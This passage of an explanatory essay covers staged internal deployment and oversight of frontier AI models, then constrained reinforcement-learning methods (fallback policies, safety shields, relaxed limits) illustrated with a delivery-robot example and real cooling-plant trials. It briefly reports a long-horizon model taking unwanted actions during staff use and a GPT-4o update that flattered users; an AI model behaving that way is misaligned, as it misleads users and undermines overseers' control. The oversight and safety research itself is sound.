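3. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and re-examines the alerts from the period of staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

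For some cybersecurity and life-science capabilities, OpenAI gives access only to experts it has vetted.

These stages resemble Microsoft's rings, but when the model moves from research to staff use, it also gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Only a few thousand employees use it at this stage, but an error could damage the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Good behaviour in isolation is also weak evidence of how the model will behave with that access, much as a policy's record in the suburbs is weak evidence of how it will perform in the town centre. According to 日本時事新聞, reviewers judge the evidence at each stage and have no fixed budget of incidents.

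*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had trained the model to work on tasks for long periods, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. If it had gone straight from testing to public release, these failures would have first appeared among its customers.

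Some requirements depend on what a model can do, regardless of its record. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. Waiting for incidents to use up a risk budget would make little sense for such a capability, because the first incident might be enormous.

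In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation for review before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

A review protects people only if it can delay a release. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, through which OpenAI's nonprofit oversees such decisions. In court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's governance, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had often asked for more information before a final review. The group calls this limited evidence that the oversight works. The two requests show that the committee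 is willing to intervene, but not how it decides when the evidence is good enough.

A fixed waiting period would leave less to such judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a minimum number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear. An auditor can easily check compliance, and the rule removes the temptation to cut testing short. But 90 days with few or easy tests may reveal less than 10 days of thorough ones, so the rule would also need to specify how much testing developers must do during the wait.

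## How can a system keep to a limit while it is still learning?

A staged rollout tests one fixed policy at a time. But many reinforcement-learning systems keep changing their policy while they operate, so the policy used for today's trips may have no track record. Most guarantees for such systems assume that the designer already has a policy that meets the limit with some margin.

### Why learning needs a safe starting policy

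Suppose the delivery company expands to a city where it has no controller and no data. Any policy it tries first might break the limit, and the company can't find out without running it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee that it will both stay within the limit from the first episode and approach the performance of the best safe policy. This holds even for very simple problems, in which the learner just chooses repeatedly among a few options. It also holds when a safe policy exists but the algorithm hasn't been given one.

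A known safe policy gives the algorithm a place to start, but it also needs the room to spare. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that makes the reason easy to see. Before each episode, their algorithm chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one. If the safe policy's expected cost is c, and U is an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost, the new policy can run in a share of episodes equal to

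> (d − c) / (U − c)

whenever U is above d. Say the incumbent's contact rate is 2% and the limit is 3%. Before the company knows anything about the new policy, U is 100%, and the new policy can drive 1/98, or about 1%, of the trips. Once the data bring U down to 7%, its share rises to 20%, and when U reaches 3% it can drive every trip. With a limit of 2.1%, the first share would be only 0.1%. With a limit of exactly 2%, it would be zero, and the company would never collect any data on the new policy.

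A narrow margin also slows learning, as a narrow Slater gap does. In the analysis by Li, Shu and colleagues, if the margin is halved, one part of the bound on lost performance takes sixteen times as many trips to shrink to the same size.

This arithmetic keeps the average within the limit, but it doesn't protect the people on a particular trip. If the new policy touches someone on every trip it drives, the overall rate is still 3%. A company would presumably want other evidence before using such a policy even on one trip in a hundred.

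The basic method also requires the company to know the safe policy's cost. If the company doesn't know it, Li, Shu and colleagues have it run the safe policy alone until the estimated margin is clearly larger than the statistical error. Their stopping rule is so cautious that, for contacts scored 0 or 1 per trip and a margin of one percentage point, it would take more than half a million trips. If the safe policy is unknown too, both papers offer algorithms that search for one first. The total violation during the search stays below a constant, however long the system runs afterwards. This bound is useful for a system that will run for millions of episodes, but all of the harm comes at the beginning, and the constant may be large.

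Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a known safe policy because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no limits. Doing nothing is safe for a robot in the depot, but a robot halfway across a road needs a fallback that can also move it to safety.

### Handing over control during an episode

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the safe policy as a fallback within each episode. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learned policy act for as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within the limit. At each step, it does the following:

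1. Add up the cost of the episode so far.
2. Take the action that the learned policy proposes, and forecast the cost of that action followed by the fallback for the rest of the episode.
3. Raise the forecast where the prediction is uncertain.
4. If the total is below d, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, let the fallback act.

Suppose the company gives each decision a cost between 0 and 1, which is higher the faster and closer a robot passes people, because contacts are too rare and come too late to be a useful signal here. It sets the limit d at 10 for a trip of 50 decisions. After 30 decisions, a robot has a total cost of 4, and the learned policy proposes to cut through a bus queue. The forecast cost of doing this and then following the incumbent is 3, plus 2 for uncertainty about how the queue will react. The total is 9, so the robot goes ahead. Ten decisions later its cost has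 reached 7, and the forecast for the next proposal is 3.5. The total would be 10.5, so the incumbent takes over. On average it should have enough of the budget left, because each earlier check set aside the incumbent's remaining cost.

SOOPER derives its uncertainty allowance from several neural networks that it trains to predict what happens next. In theory, the forecast should be the highest cost under any model that fits the data. That is too hard to compute, so SOOPER adds a penalty proportional to the networks' disagreement. But networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If no robot has met a guide dog, all the networks may wrongly predict that the dog will step aside.

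SOOPER trains the learned policy inside these same networks, where a crash does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would have taken over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more by staying in control. A bonus also encourages it to visit situations where the networks' predictions differ. The resulting data shrink the uncertainty allowance, so the fallback takes over less often.

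Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with starting policies trained under slightly wrong physics. On all five, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, using a starting policy from a simple physics simulator. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five training runs, the reward roughly doubled and the average cost never exceeded the limit.

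The race car is the only real machine in the main experiments described here on staying within a limit, and encouragingly, a crude simulator was enough to produce a usable fallback for it. But driving a small car among stationary tyres is much easier than steering a robot along a crowded pavement. The proof also assumes that, from every state, the fallback's future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. This may not hold if the fallback is an existing controller that has always driven round crowds and never had to get a robot out of one.

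### What an error in the forecast costs

*RBGA*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), has no trusted fallback and depends entirely on its cost forecasts. It combines a guide, which is a fixed policy learned from recorded data, with a second policy that keeps learning. Early in training, the guide may act during the first part of each episode. At each of those steps, the algorithm compares the forecast cost of each policy's proposed action with the remaining budget. It follows the guide if the guide's action fits the budget and its forecast cost isn't much higher than the alternative's. Otherwise, it follows the learning policy if that policy's action fits. If neither action fits, it takes the one with the lower forecast cost, even though that action is forecast to exceed the budget.

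Either policy may be unsafe, because even the guide can fail in situations its data didn't cover. When a chosen action appears to fit the budget, the guarantee is only that the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost is at most d plus the largest forecast error. These errors can add up over an episode. Suppose the guide acts for 50 steps on average, and at most 100, and each forecast can be wrong by 0.1. Even if the algorithm accepts the guide's proposals only when they look no more costly than the alternative, the guide could add 10 to the expected cost (50 steps × 2 forecasts × 0.1). If the learning policy breaks the limit by itself, that excess is added to the 10.

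Yu and colleagues compared the method with others on four simulated tasks in which robotic hands pass objects, with a cost limit of 30. The method kept costs close to the limit and had the best rewards and success rates. Staying close to the limit may be good enough for a robotic hand, but if the limit is the most harm a company will accept, the algorithm needs a safety margin large enough to cover forecast errors.

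### Turning one budget into a limit for each step

A limit on the total lets a robot use up its whole allowance in one dangerous minute. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the allowance over the episode instead. The method, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, recalculates a limit before every step:

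> limit for the next step = budget left / steps left

If the proposed action's estimated cost is above this limit, the shield replaces it with a safer action. The shield also multiplies the limit by a factor below 1 when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

Here is how the delivery robot's budget of 10 might run down over 50 decisions, ignoring the traffic factor.

| Decisions made | Cost so far | Budget left | Limit for the next decision |
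|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 7 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 49 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

Between the 10th and 20th decisions, the robot incurred a cost of 5, more than twice what the rule allows. This can happen only if the shield's estimates of some costs were wrong or no available action had a low enough cost. Otherwise, each step would use at most its equal share of the budget and the limit for later steps would never fall, so the budget rule becomes stricter only after one of these problems occurs.

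The limit of 2.5 in the last row allows any decision, because no decision can count for more than 1. The drawback is that a robot that has driven carefully for 49 decisions may drive at any speed and at any distance from people on the 50th. The company could prevent this by adding a fixed maximum for each decision.

In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy used the same trained policy with and without the shield, so the improvement comes from replacing actions, not from better training. However, Tomashevskiy did not test a shield whose limit stays fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the changing limit contributed. The improvement was smaller when cars had to merge into the most changeable traffic, where the collision rate fell from 2.5% to 2.0%. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments used few training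 runs, and that the guarantee requires accurate cost estimates and a safe enough alternative at every step.

A rule that looks only at the next step can also lead a robot into a trap. Driving into an empty underpass is safe in itself, but the only way out may be through a crowd. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) addresses this by allowing an action only if some policy could follow it and keep the total expected future cost within the remaining budget. The method uses recorded data to learn the lowest expected future cost possible after each action.

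Brahmanage and Kumar show that when outcomes are random, starting with a budget of d and subtracting each cost as it occurs is not enough to keep to the limit. Suppose a robot has a budget of 2 left and considers a short cut. The short cut is crowded half the time, and the rest of the trip then costs at least 4; otherwise, the rest of the trip need cost nothing. The lowest expected cost is 2, so the short cut is allowed. If it is crowded, the robot goes over its budget by at least 2. If it is clear, the robot still has a budget of 2, which it may spend on driving faster. The average cost could then be 3, although the limit was 2.

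The solution is to adjust the budget for luck. Without discounting, the update is

> new budget = lowest possible cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest possible cost expected from the chosen action)

In the example, the corrected rule sets the robot's budget at 4 if the way is crowded and 0 if it is clear, which averages to 2. The rule limits only this average, so people in the crowded street still face a cost of 4. SOOPER seems to have the original rule's problem, because it also subtracts actual costs from a fixed total. A company should examine SOOPER's guarantee carefully before relying on it where costs vary a lot by chance.

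Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 simulated benchmark tasks, and its average result was within the limit on every one. Individual results varied widely, and on one task the average was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10. They also used about two years of ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait to train a policy for steering a vessel through heavy traffic. Under this policy, the vessel came within 555 metres of another ship in 26% of test episodes, compared with 30% for the human captains, and reached its destination in 88%. The test was a simulation in which the other ships followed their recorded paths and couldn't react.

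The proof assumes exact values for the lowest possible costs, but in practice a neural network estimates them. The finished policy also learns to stay within the permitted actions by imitating examples of them, and no separate check blocks a bad action. An underestimated cost can therefore allow a dangerous action without any sign of a problem.

### Changing the limit after deployment

The company may want a stricter limit on the day of a street festival, but a policy trained for one value of d would normally need retraining. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid retraining by training a single policy to cover every possible budget. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) train several policies from recorded data and switch between them.

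One of their policies maximises reward and ignores cost, and another minimises cost and ignores reward. Others can fall in between, but two turned out to be nearly as good as four or eight. At each step, every policy proposes an action, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. Discard any action for which the cost so far plus the forecast of future cost exceeds the limit.
2. Choose the remaining action with the highest forecast reward.
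3. If no action remains, choose the one with the lowest forecast cost.

The limit appears only in the first step, so an operator can lower it from 10 to 5 on the morning of the festival and the robots will adjust immediately. An operator can just as easily raise it on a busy day, so the company should decide beforehand who may change the limit.

On the same 38 simulated tasks, the better version of this method stayed within the limit on 34, averaged over three limits. The only competing method that could also change its limit without retraining stayed within it on 19. Chemingui and colleagues then tried a wider range of limits.

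| Limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks | Limit on the other tasks | Policy switching: tasks within the limit | Rival: tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The method was therefore least reliable when the limit was strictest, which is when a company would most want it to work. One likely reason is that a forecast error of 3 matters much more when the limit is 5 than when it is 80. Chemingui and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind.

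Forecasts of cost have to be more accurate than forecasts of reward. The algorithm can choose the most rewarding action as long as it ranks the proposals correctly, but it needs the right number to decide whether an action fits the budget. Chemingui and colleagues tried using fitted Q-evaluation, the method that learns a predictor from logged data, for both forecasts. It predicted so often that actions would exceed the limit that the algorithm kept choosing the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. Using fitted Q-evaluation for the reward alone did not cause this problem.

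The guarantee assumes a perfect cost forecast, and even then it lets the expected total exceed the limit, because actions have random outcomes. If the lowest possible future cost can differ by up to ε between the outcomes of a single action, the excess can reach ε for each remaining step. With ε = 0.1 and 50 decisions, a robot with a limit of 10 could have an expected cost of 15. To guarantee 10, the company would have to set the limit at 5.

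### When the limit itself is an estimate

All of these methods assume that the limit d is given. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider systems that must estimate it while they learn, such as a car on unfamiliar roads or a trial of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. They call such limits stochastic thresholds. Each time their algorithm acts, it observes a noisy sample of the limit along with the reward and the cost.

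Suppose the delivery company wants its robots to leave pedestrians enough room, but doesn't know how much room people in the new city expect. It asks passers-by, and their answers average 60 centimetres, with a statistical error of plus or minus 10. A pessimistic limit would keep the robots 70 centimetres away, and an optimistic one 50. Zuo and He analyse both choices and suggest that a designer can also use a value in between.

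Expectations can change, so the algorithm averages only a window of recent samples. The window grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and might cover the latest half of them. This keeps enough data for a precise estimate, but makes the algorithm slow to adjust to a late change. If expectations shift after episode 900, four fifths of the samples in the window are still out of date at episode 1,000.

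Under this guarantee, violations become rarer or smaller, but they don't stop. Zuo and He prove that, in environments with a finite number of states and actions, the total violation grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. After a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on the total is ten times as large, and the bound on the average per episode is a tenth of what it was. The total also allows episodes that do better than the limit to offset those that do worse, which Stradi and colleagues reject for physical harm.

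Being pessimistic doesn't solve the problem of the first episodes either. The proof requires a policy that can meet the pessimistic limit with room to spare, but no policy can do so before there are any samples, because the error is then as large as the whole range of possible values. The company would still have to choose a fixed distance for its first trips. The method also needs samples that measure what is safe or acceptable. Passers-by can say how much room they would like, but their answers don't show how far a robot needs to stay from a toddler to avoid an accident.

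## When have limits turned out to be impossible to meet?

People who know a system well can still set limits that its controller cannot satisfy. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* gives an unusually detailed account of this. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, describe a learning agent that ran two real cooling plants. They had no faithful simulator, and they found some of the impossible limits only once the agent was in control.

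### Two cooling plants and 83 limits

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both plants chilled water, which carried heat out of the buildings. The existing controller used hand-written rules to choose which chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run and what temperatures to aim for. The agent chose these settings instead, every five minutes, and earned reward for using less energy.

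The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their requirements as inequalities. With their help and Trane's, the engineers set 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might cap a chiller's target temperature at 42°F, and the agent can always obey it by never proposing anything higher. A sensor limit might require the chilled water to stay at or below 45°F. The water temperature also depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the agent has to forecast it. One sensor limit was a nested formula that combined other measurements with values the managers could change.

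The managers could tolerate small, occasional breaches of the sensor limits. The engineers considered penalizing each breach but found it very hard to get specific figures from anyone, so they had the agent treat all the sensor limits as firm and rely on its forecasts to stay within them.

### The filter

At each step, the agent did the following:

1. List up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey the action limits.
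2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to forecast the energy use and the limited sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard the combination if any forecast, with an allowance for doubt, breaks a sensor limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest forecast energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of steps, try a promising but uncertain combination instead.

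For an upper limit u, a combination passes the third step only if

> μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten forecasts and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. The engineers set α at 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average forecast is 44.6°F. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the total is 44.9 and the combination passes. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the total is 45.2 and it fails. The filter thus has a safety margin that widens where the networks disagree, but no confidence parameter, so nobody can say how often a combination that passes will break the limit.

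### Tests in place of an offline check

At the start, the engineers had less than a year of data from the incumbent controller. Its rules were deterministic and many settings had never changed, so the engineers could learn little from the log about what other settings would do. A network trained on the log could predict its energy use well from the weather and the cooling demand without using the settings, which made the network useless for choosing between them.

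The engineers wrote tests based on what cooling experts knew. At a demand of about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. A test would take a recorded situation with two chillers running, change only the number of chillers to one, and check whether the model's forecast changed by about the right amount. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships and averaged the errors into a single score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

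Early models failed because their forecasts didn't respond to the settings. The engineers improved them by giving each group of forecasts only the inputs that mattered to it, and kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. They accepted a larger prediction error in some cases to get a model that responded to its settings. Even then, the model didn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so they stopped training on the incumbent's data and used only the agent's own, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

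These tests could expose a model that misrepresented how the plant behaved. But a model could pass them all and still forecast temperatures with an error of half a degree, which is enough to break a limit. The tests also couldn't show whether any combination of settings satisfied all 83 limits at once.

### How the impossible limits came to light

At some steps the filter left the agent with no permitted action, which the engineers traced to conflicting limits. To take a simplified example, the plants had a rule against switching a chiller on and off more than once in two hours. Suppose the managers also want two pumps running whenever two chillers run, and only one pump when demand is low. Each rule is sensible, but if demand drops an hour after the second chiller starts, no combination of settings obeys all three.

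The sensor filter can also reject every action by itself. It forecasts the highest reading from now on, so if the water is already at 46°F and the limit is 45°F, an accurate forecast rules out every action, including the one that would cool the water fastest. Uncertainty in the forecast can have the same effect. If the average forecast is 44.6°F for every action, with a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the filter rejects them all, although the water would probably stay below 45°F. An empty list therefore doesn't prove that the plant can't meet the limit, just as "No Solution Found" from a statistical test may only mean that there are too few data.

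When the list was empty, the agent handed control back to the incumbent. The incumbent also took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and the engineers and Trane could switch the agent off at any time. An impossible limit therefore reduced energy savings but did not leave the building without cooling.

The other evidence came from the engineers' regular comparisons of the incumbent's decisions with the agent's. Several times, the incumbent had taken an action that the agent would also have chosen if the limits had allowed it. At other times, the incumbent and the agent were both breaking the same sensor limits.

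If an accepted controller breaks a new limit, the limit may be stricter than anyone needs, or the controller may have been doing harm that nobody measured. The delivery company's present robots, for example, have a contact rate of 2%, so they would break a limit of 1%, but that limit could still be right. Someone has to know what the limit is meant to protect, which is why the engineers took each case to Trane instead of automatically raising the limit to whatever the incumbent did.

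### Loosening the limits, and the result

To fix an empty list, the engineers identified the conflicting limits, asked which ones the plant needed, and changed the rest. They also relaxed other limits that were stricter for the agent than for the incumbent. They describe the work as slow and error-prone, but necessary.

Some problems came from the measurements. The engineers found sensors that used different units from the limits. A limit of 7°C on chilled water is reasonable, but if the sensor reports Fahrenheit, the water would have to be frozen solid to read 7. Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the pipe sensor would read 45°F. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm even though the reading was within the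 limit.

Each live trial lasted three months. The agent and the incumbent ran the plant on alternate days, and the engineers ignored the first two hours after each handover. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Detailed results on sensor limits are available for one trial, where the agent stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the incumbent did.

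The savings are impressive for a system that learned on the real plant, especially since the incumbent's rules had been improved beforehand. The trials were too short to test each change separately, so it is unclear how much the looser limits contributed. People also revised some limits after watching the agent, which makes the compliance record less independent than it looks. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment runs close to its capacity. A cooling limit is most likely to be impossible to meet on those days, but the trials took place mainly in the milder season between summer and winter.

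### Limits that leave nothing useful to do

In the cooling plants, an empty list showed that a limit was impossible to meet. There is no such sign when an agent always has the option of doing nothing, because it can meet the limit while earning almost no reward. An experimenter with a simulator can find out whether the limit is the cause by raising it and training again, but the delivery company, which has no simulator, would see only that its robots hardly move.

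Correcting a limit that is too lax can also make it too strict. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* learns a cost from people's judgements of which episodes are safer. The standard model for such comparisons learns the order of the episodes better than the size of their costs, so it tends to underestimate the average cost when a few episodes have very high costs. The method corrects for this with a "dead zone", which trains the model to score unsafe episodes well above the cut-off. This makes the learned limit stricter, but if the dead zone is too wide, the limit will exclude policies that the same people would have accepted.

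### Limits stricter than the logged policy

A company that wants to improve on its current system will often set a limit that the system violated in its logged data. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, tested how an algorithm performs when it must learn from such a log without further trials. They generated 10,000 small random environments with 50 states and four actions. One of the actions never added to the quantity being limited, so every limit could be met and any failure would be due to the algorithm.

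The limit was an average cost of 0.1 per step, with later steps counting for less. The policy that produced the log had a cost of 0.09 in one set of tests and 0.11 in another. In the first set, algorithms that stayed close to the logged behaviour kept to the limit better than one that relied on a model fitted to the log. In the second, staying close meant copying a policy that broke the limit, and all the competing algorithms far exceeded it.

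Lee and colleagues' algorithm, COptiDICE, generally met the limit in both cases. It reweights the log to get a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost, much as CoinDICE does for its confidence intervals, and raises the penalty on cost until this estimate is within the limit.

Lee and colleagues then kept the same logs and varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12. The other algorithms did worst at the strictest limits, while COptiDICE remained reliable throughout, though it gave up some reward when the log was very small. These results suggest that an algorithm can meet a limit somewhat below the logged policy's cost if it allows for errors in its estimates. However, the largest reduction was 27%, from 0.11 to 0.08, and the delivery company wants to cut its contact rate by half.

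The log also has to contain the safer actions. Lee and colleagues point out that when the log doesn't cover every situation and action, their algorithm in effect solves a smaller problem containing only the ones it does cover. If the company's incumbent is deterministic, the only policy in that smaller problem is the incumbent itself, with its 2% contact rate. No policy in the smaller problem can then meet a 1% limit, even if the real robots could meet it just by slowing down near people.

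### Why a nearly impossible limit is expensive

Even when a limit is feasible, learning to meet it may take more trials than anyone can afford. Liu and colleagues calculated how many episodes an algorithm needs if its final policy must not exceed the limit at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

> S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of decisions in an episode, ε the acceptable loss of reward and ζ the Slater gap. If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the number falls to

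> S × A × H³ / ε²

The difference comes from the safety margin. A margin of Δ can reduce reward by up to H × Δ/ζ, so to keep that loss within ε/2, the algorithm can use a margin of at most εζ/2H. It must then estimate costs accurately enough that the error fits within this margin. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the margin requires four times as many episodes. Replacing ε with εζ/2H in the second formula gives the first, apart from a factor of 4.

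The ratio of the two formulas is (H/ζ)². Suppose the delivery company scores each of a trip's 50 decisions from 0 to 1 for closeness to people and limits the total to 10.

| Expected cost of the safest policy | Slater gap | Episodes needed for zero violation, compared with a small permitted violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 times as many |
| 9 | 1 | 2,500 times as many |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 250,000 times as many |

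These figures aren't forecasts, because the constants are missing, but they show how quickly the requirement grows as the limit approaches the best that any policy can do. Earlier work had proved a lower bound with the same inverse square of the gap, so a better algorithm wouldn't avoid this growth in the worst case. That bound holds even for a learner that can try any action in any situation, so a faithful simulator would make the extra trials harmless but wouldn't reduce the number needed.

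The algorithm also needs the gap as an input to set its margin, but a company without a simulator rarely knows the gap. When the limit is below the incumbent's cost, the company can't use the incumbent to get even a lower bound on the gap. If the company guesses too high, it will plan too few trials.

### Relaxing a limit for a price

The cooling engineers decided case by case which limits to relax. *Resilient Control* (Chamon, Amice and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general rule for deciding, to keep a system running when a disruption makes its original requirements unworkable. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) applied the idea to machine learning. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro) extended it to reinforcement learning with an algorithm that searches for the policy and the limits together.

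The rule gives each limit some slack, s, and charges a price for it, h(s). With a single limit, the problem becomes

> choose the policy π and the slack s ≥ 0 that maximise E[R] − h(s), subject to E[C] ≤ d + s

The penalty for slack rises faster as the slack grows. The best amount of slack is the point where a little more would add as much to the penalty as to the reward.

Suppose the delivery company starts with a limit of 1%. Loosening it lets the robots drive faster, which at first gains the company €3 per trip for each percentage point of slack. This gain falls by €2 for each point already allowed, so after s points it is 3 − 2s. If the price of slack is k × s², another point costs 2ks. The gain equals the cost when s = 3/(2 + 2k).

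| Price factor, k | Slack, in percentage points | Relaxed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| 14 | 0.10 | 1.10% |
| 49 | 0.03 | 1.03% |

If no policy that delivers parcels can get below 1.4%, the slack will be at least 0.4 percentage points no matter how high the penalty on it is, unless the company prefers to stop delivering.

The company doesn't need to know the gain in advance, because the algorithm can find the balance during training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024) uses a version of this approach for models that predict quantities such as electricity demand, with a limit on the error at each future time step. Like other Lagrangian methods, it adjusts a penalty for each limit, but it also adjusts the slack. It increases the slack if the penalty is higher than the disadvantage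 assigned to a little more slack, and reduces it if the penalty is lower.

Without this extra update, an impossible limit makes the penalty rise throughout training, until the original objective has almost no effect. With the update, the rising penalty loosens the limit until the model can meet it, and then both the penalty and the limit stabilize.

### Does this let performance buy safety?

It does, and the method makes the exchange explicit. Whether the exchange is acceptable depends on who sets the price and who is harmed. In the example above, the company gains €3 and the extra contacts happen to people on the pavement.

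The weight on relaxing a limit is also as hard to choose as the penalties that Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid by using limits. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuning language models, multiplies the squared slack by a factor β. A very large β brings back the original limits. The right amount of relaxation is generally unknown beforehand, so the designer has to tune β. The cooling engineers had already tried and failed to get such figures from people who knew their plants well. One advantage over an ordinary penalty is that the result is a limit, and managers who can't say whether k should be 1 or 5 may still have a firm opinion about a contact rate of 1.75%.

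Another drawback of a squared price is that the first bit of slack costs almost nothing, so the method relaxes every limit that reduces reward at all, including limits the system could have met. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their controller may violate the original requirements even under mild disturbances. A designer can prevent this by charging for slack from the start. If each contact does €400 of harm, as in the earlier illustration, one percentage point of slack costs €4 per trip but gains only €3, so the limit stays at 1%.

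The rule also weights the penalty for violations by how likely each disruption is, so it permits larger violations in rarer conditions. This makes sense for a robot that loses a motor, because preparing fully for every unlikely fault could make it useless on ordinary days. It is much harder to defend for an annual street festival, where the crowd would have a looser limit than people on a normal day only because festivals are rare.

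The best argument for the method is that refusing to relax an impossible limit doesn't make anyone safer if the system keeps running. The robots will exceed 1% anyway, by an amount nobody has chosen. The company could take the robots off the pavement instead, and for some harms it should. Chamon and colleagues accept that a worst-case design may be the only sensible choice for critical requirements, and they don't present resilience as a replacement for strict ones. The limits at the cooling plants were divided in a similar way, with no exceptions to the action limits and some tolerance on the sensor limits.

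For a company without a simulator, the calculation is safer as advice than as an automatic rule. Both sides of the balance depend on estimates, and if the model overestimates the benefit of faster driving, the algorithm will relax the limit without achieving the expected gain. The penalties still show which limit reduces reward the most, and engineers can take that limit to someone who knows why it exists, as the cooling engineers did with Trane. If the company lets the algorithm adjust the limit, it can cap the slack at one percentage point so that the relaxed limit never rises above the incumbent's 2%.

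## When have limits turned out to be far too loose?

People usually notice when a limit is impossible to meet, because the system runs out of permitted actions or stops doing anything useful. When a limit is too loose, the system stays within it and keeps working, so the first sign of trouble may be an injury.

After an accident, a limit that was too loose can look much like a sensing failure or a missing limit. Suppose one of the delivery company's robots hits a pedestrian at full speed. If the company allowed full speed near people, its limit was too loose. If it required walking pace near people but the robot's camera had failed, the sensing was at fault. If nobody had thought to restrict speed near people, the limit was missing. To tell these apart, the company can ask whether a stricter number would have prevented the harm.

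| Case | Number | Main fault | Learned or set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents, 2024 | 5 unsafe steps per episode | It capped the wrong quantity | Learned policy, hand-set limit |
| Simulated robots, 2026 | Cost target of 25, cut to 5 | It had little effect on the policy | Learned policy, hand-set target |
| Uber's test car, 2018 | One-second delay and two braking limits | Uber chose the delay to avoid false alarms | Hand-set rules in a developmental driving system |
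| Tesla's rolling stops, 2020–22 | 5.6 mph | It allowed cars to pass stop signs without stopping | Hand-set rule |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None for flattery | The limit was missing | Learned behaviour, release decided by people |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | A threshold on a risk score | It needed testing at each hospital | Learned score, hand-set threshold |

### Brief and prolonged violations

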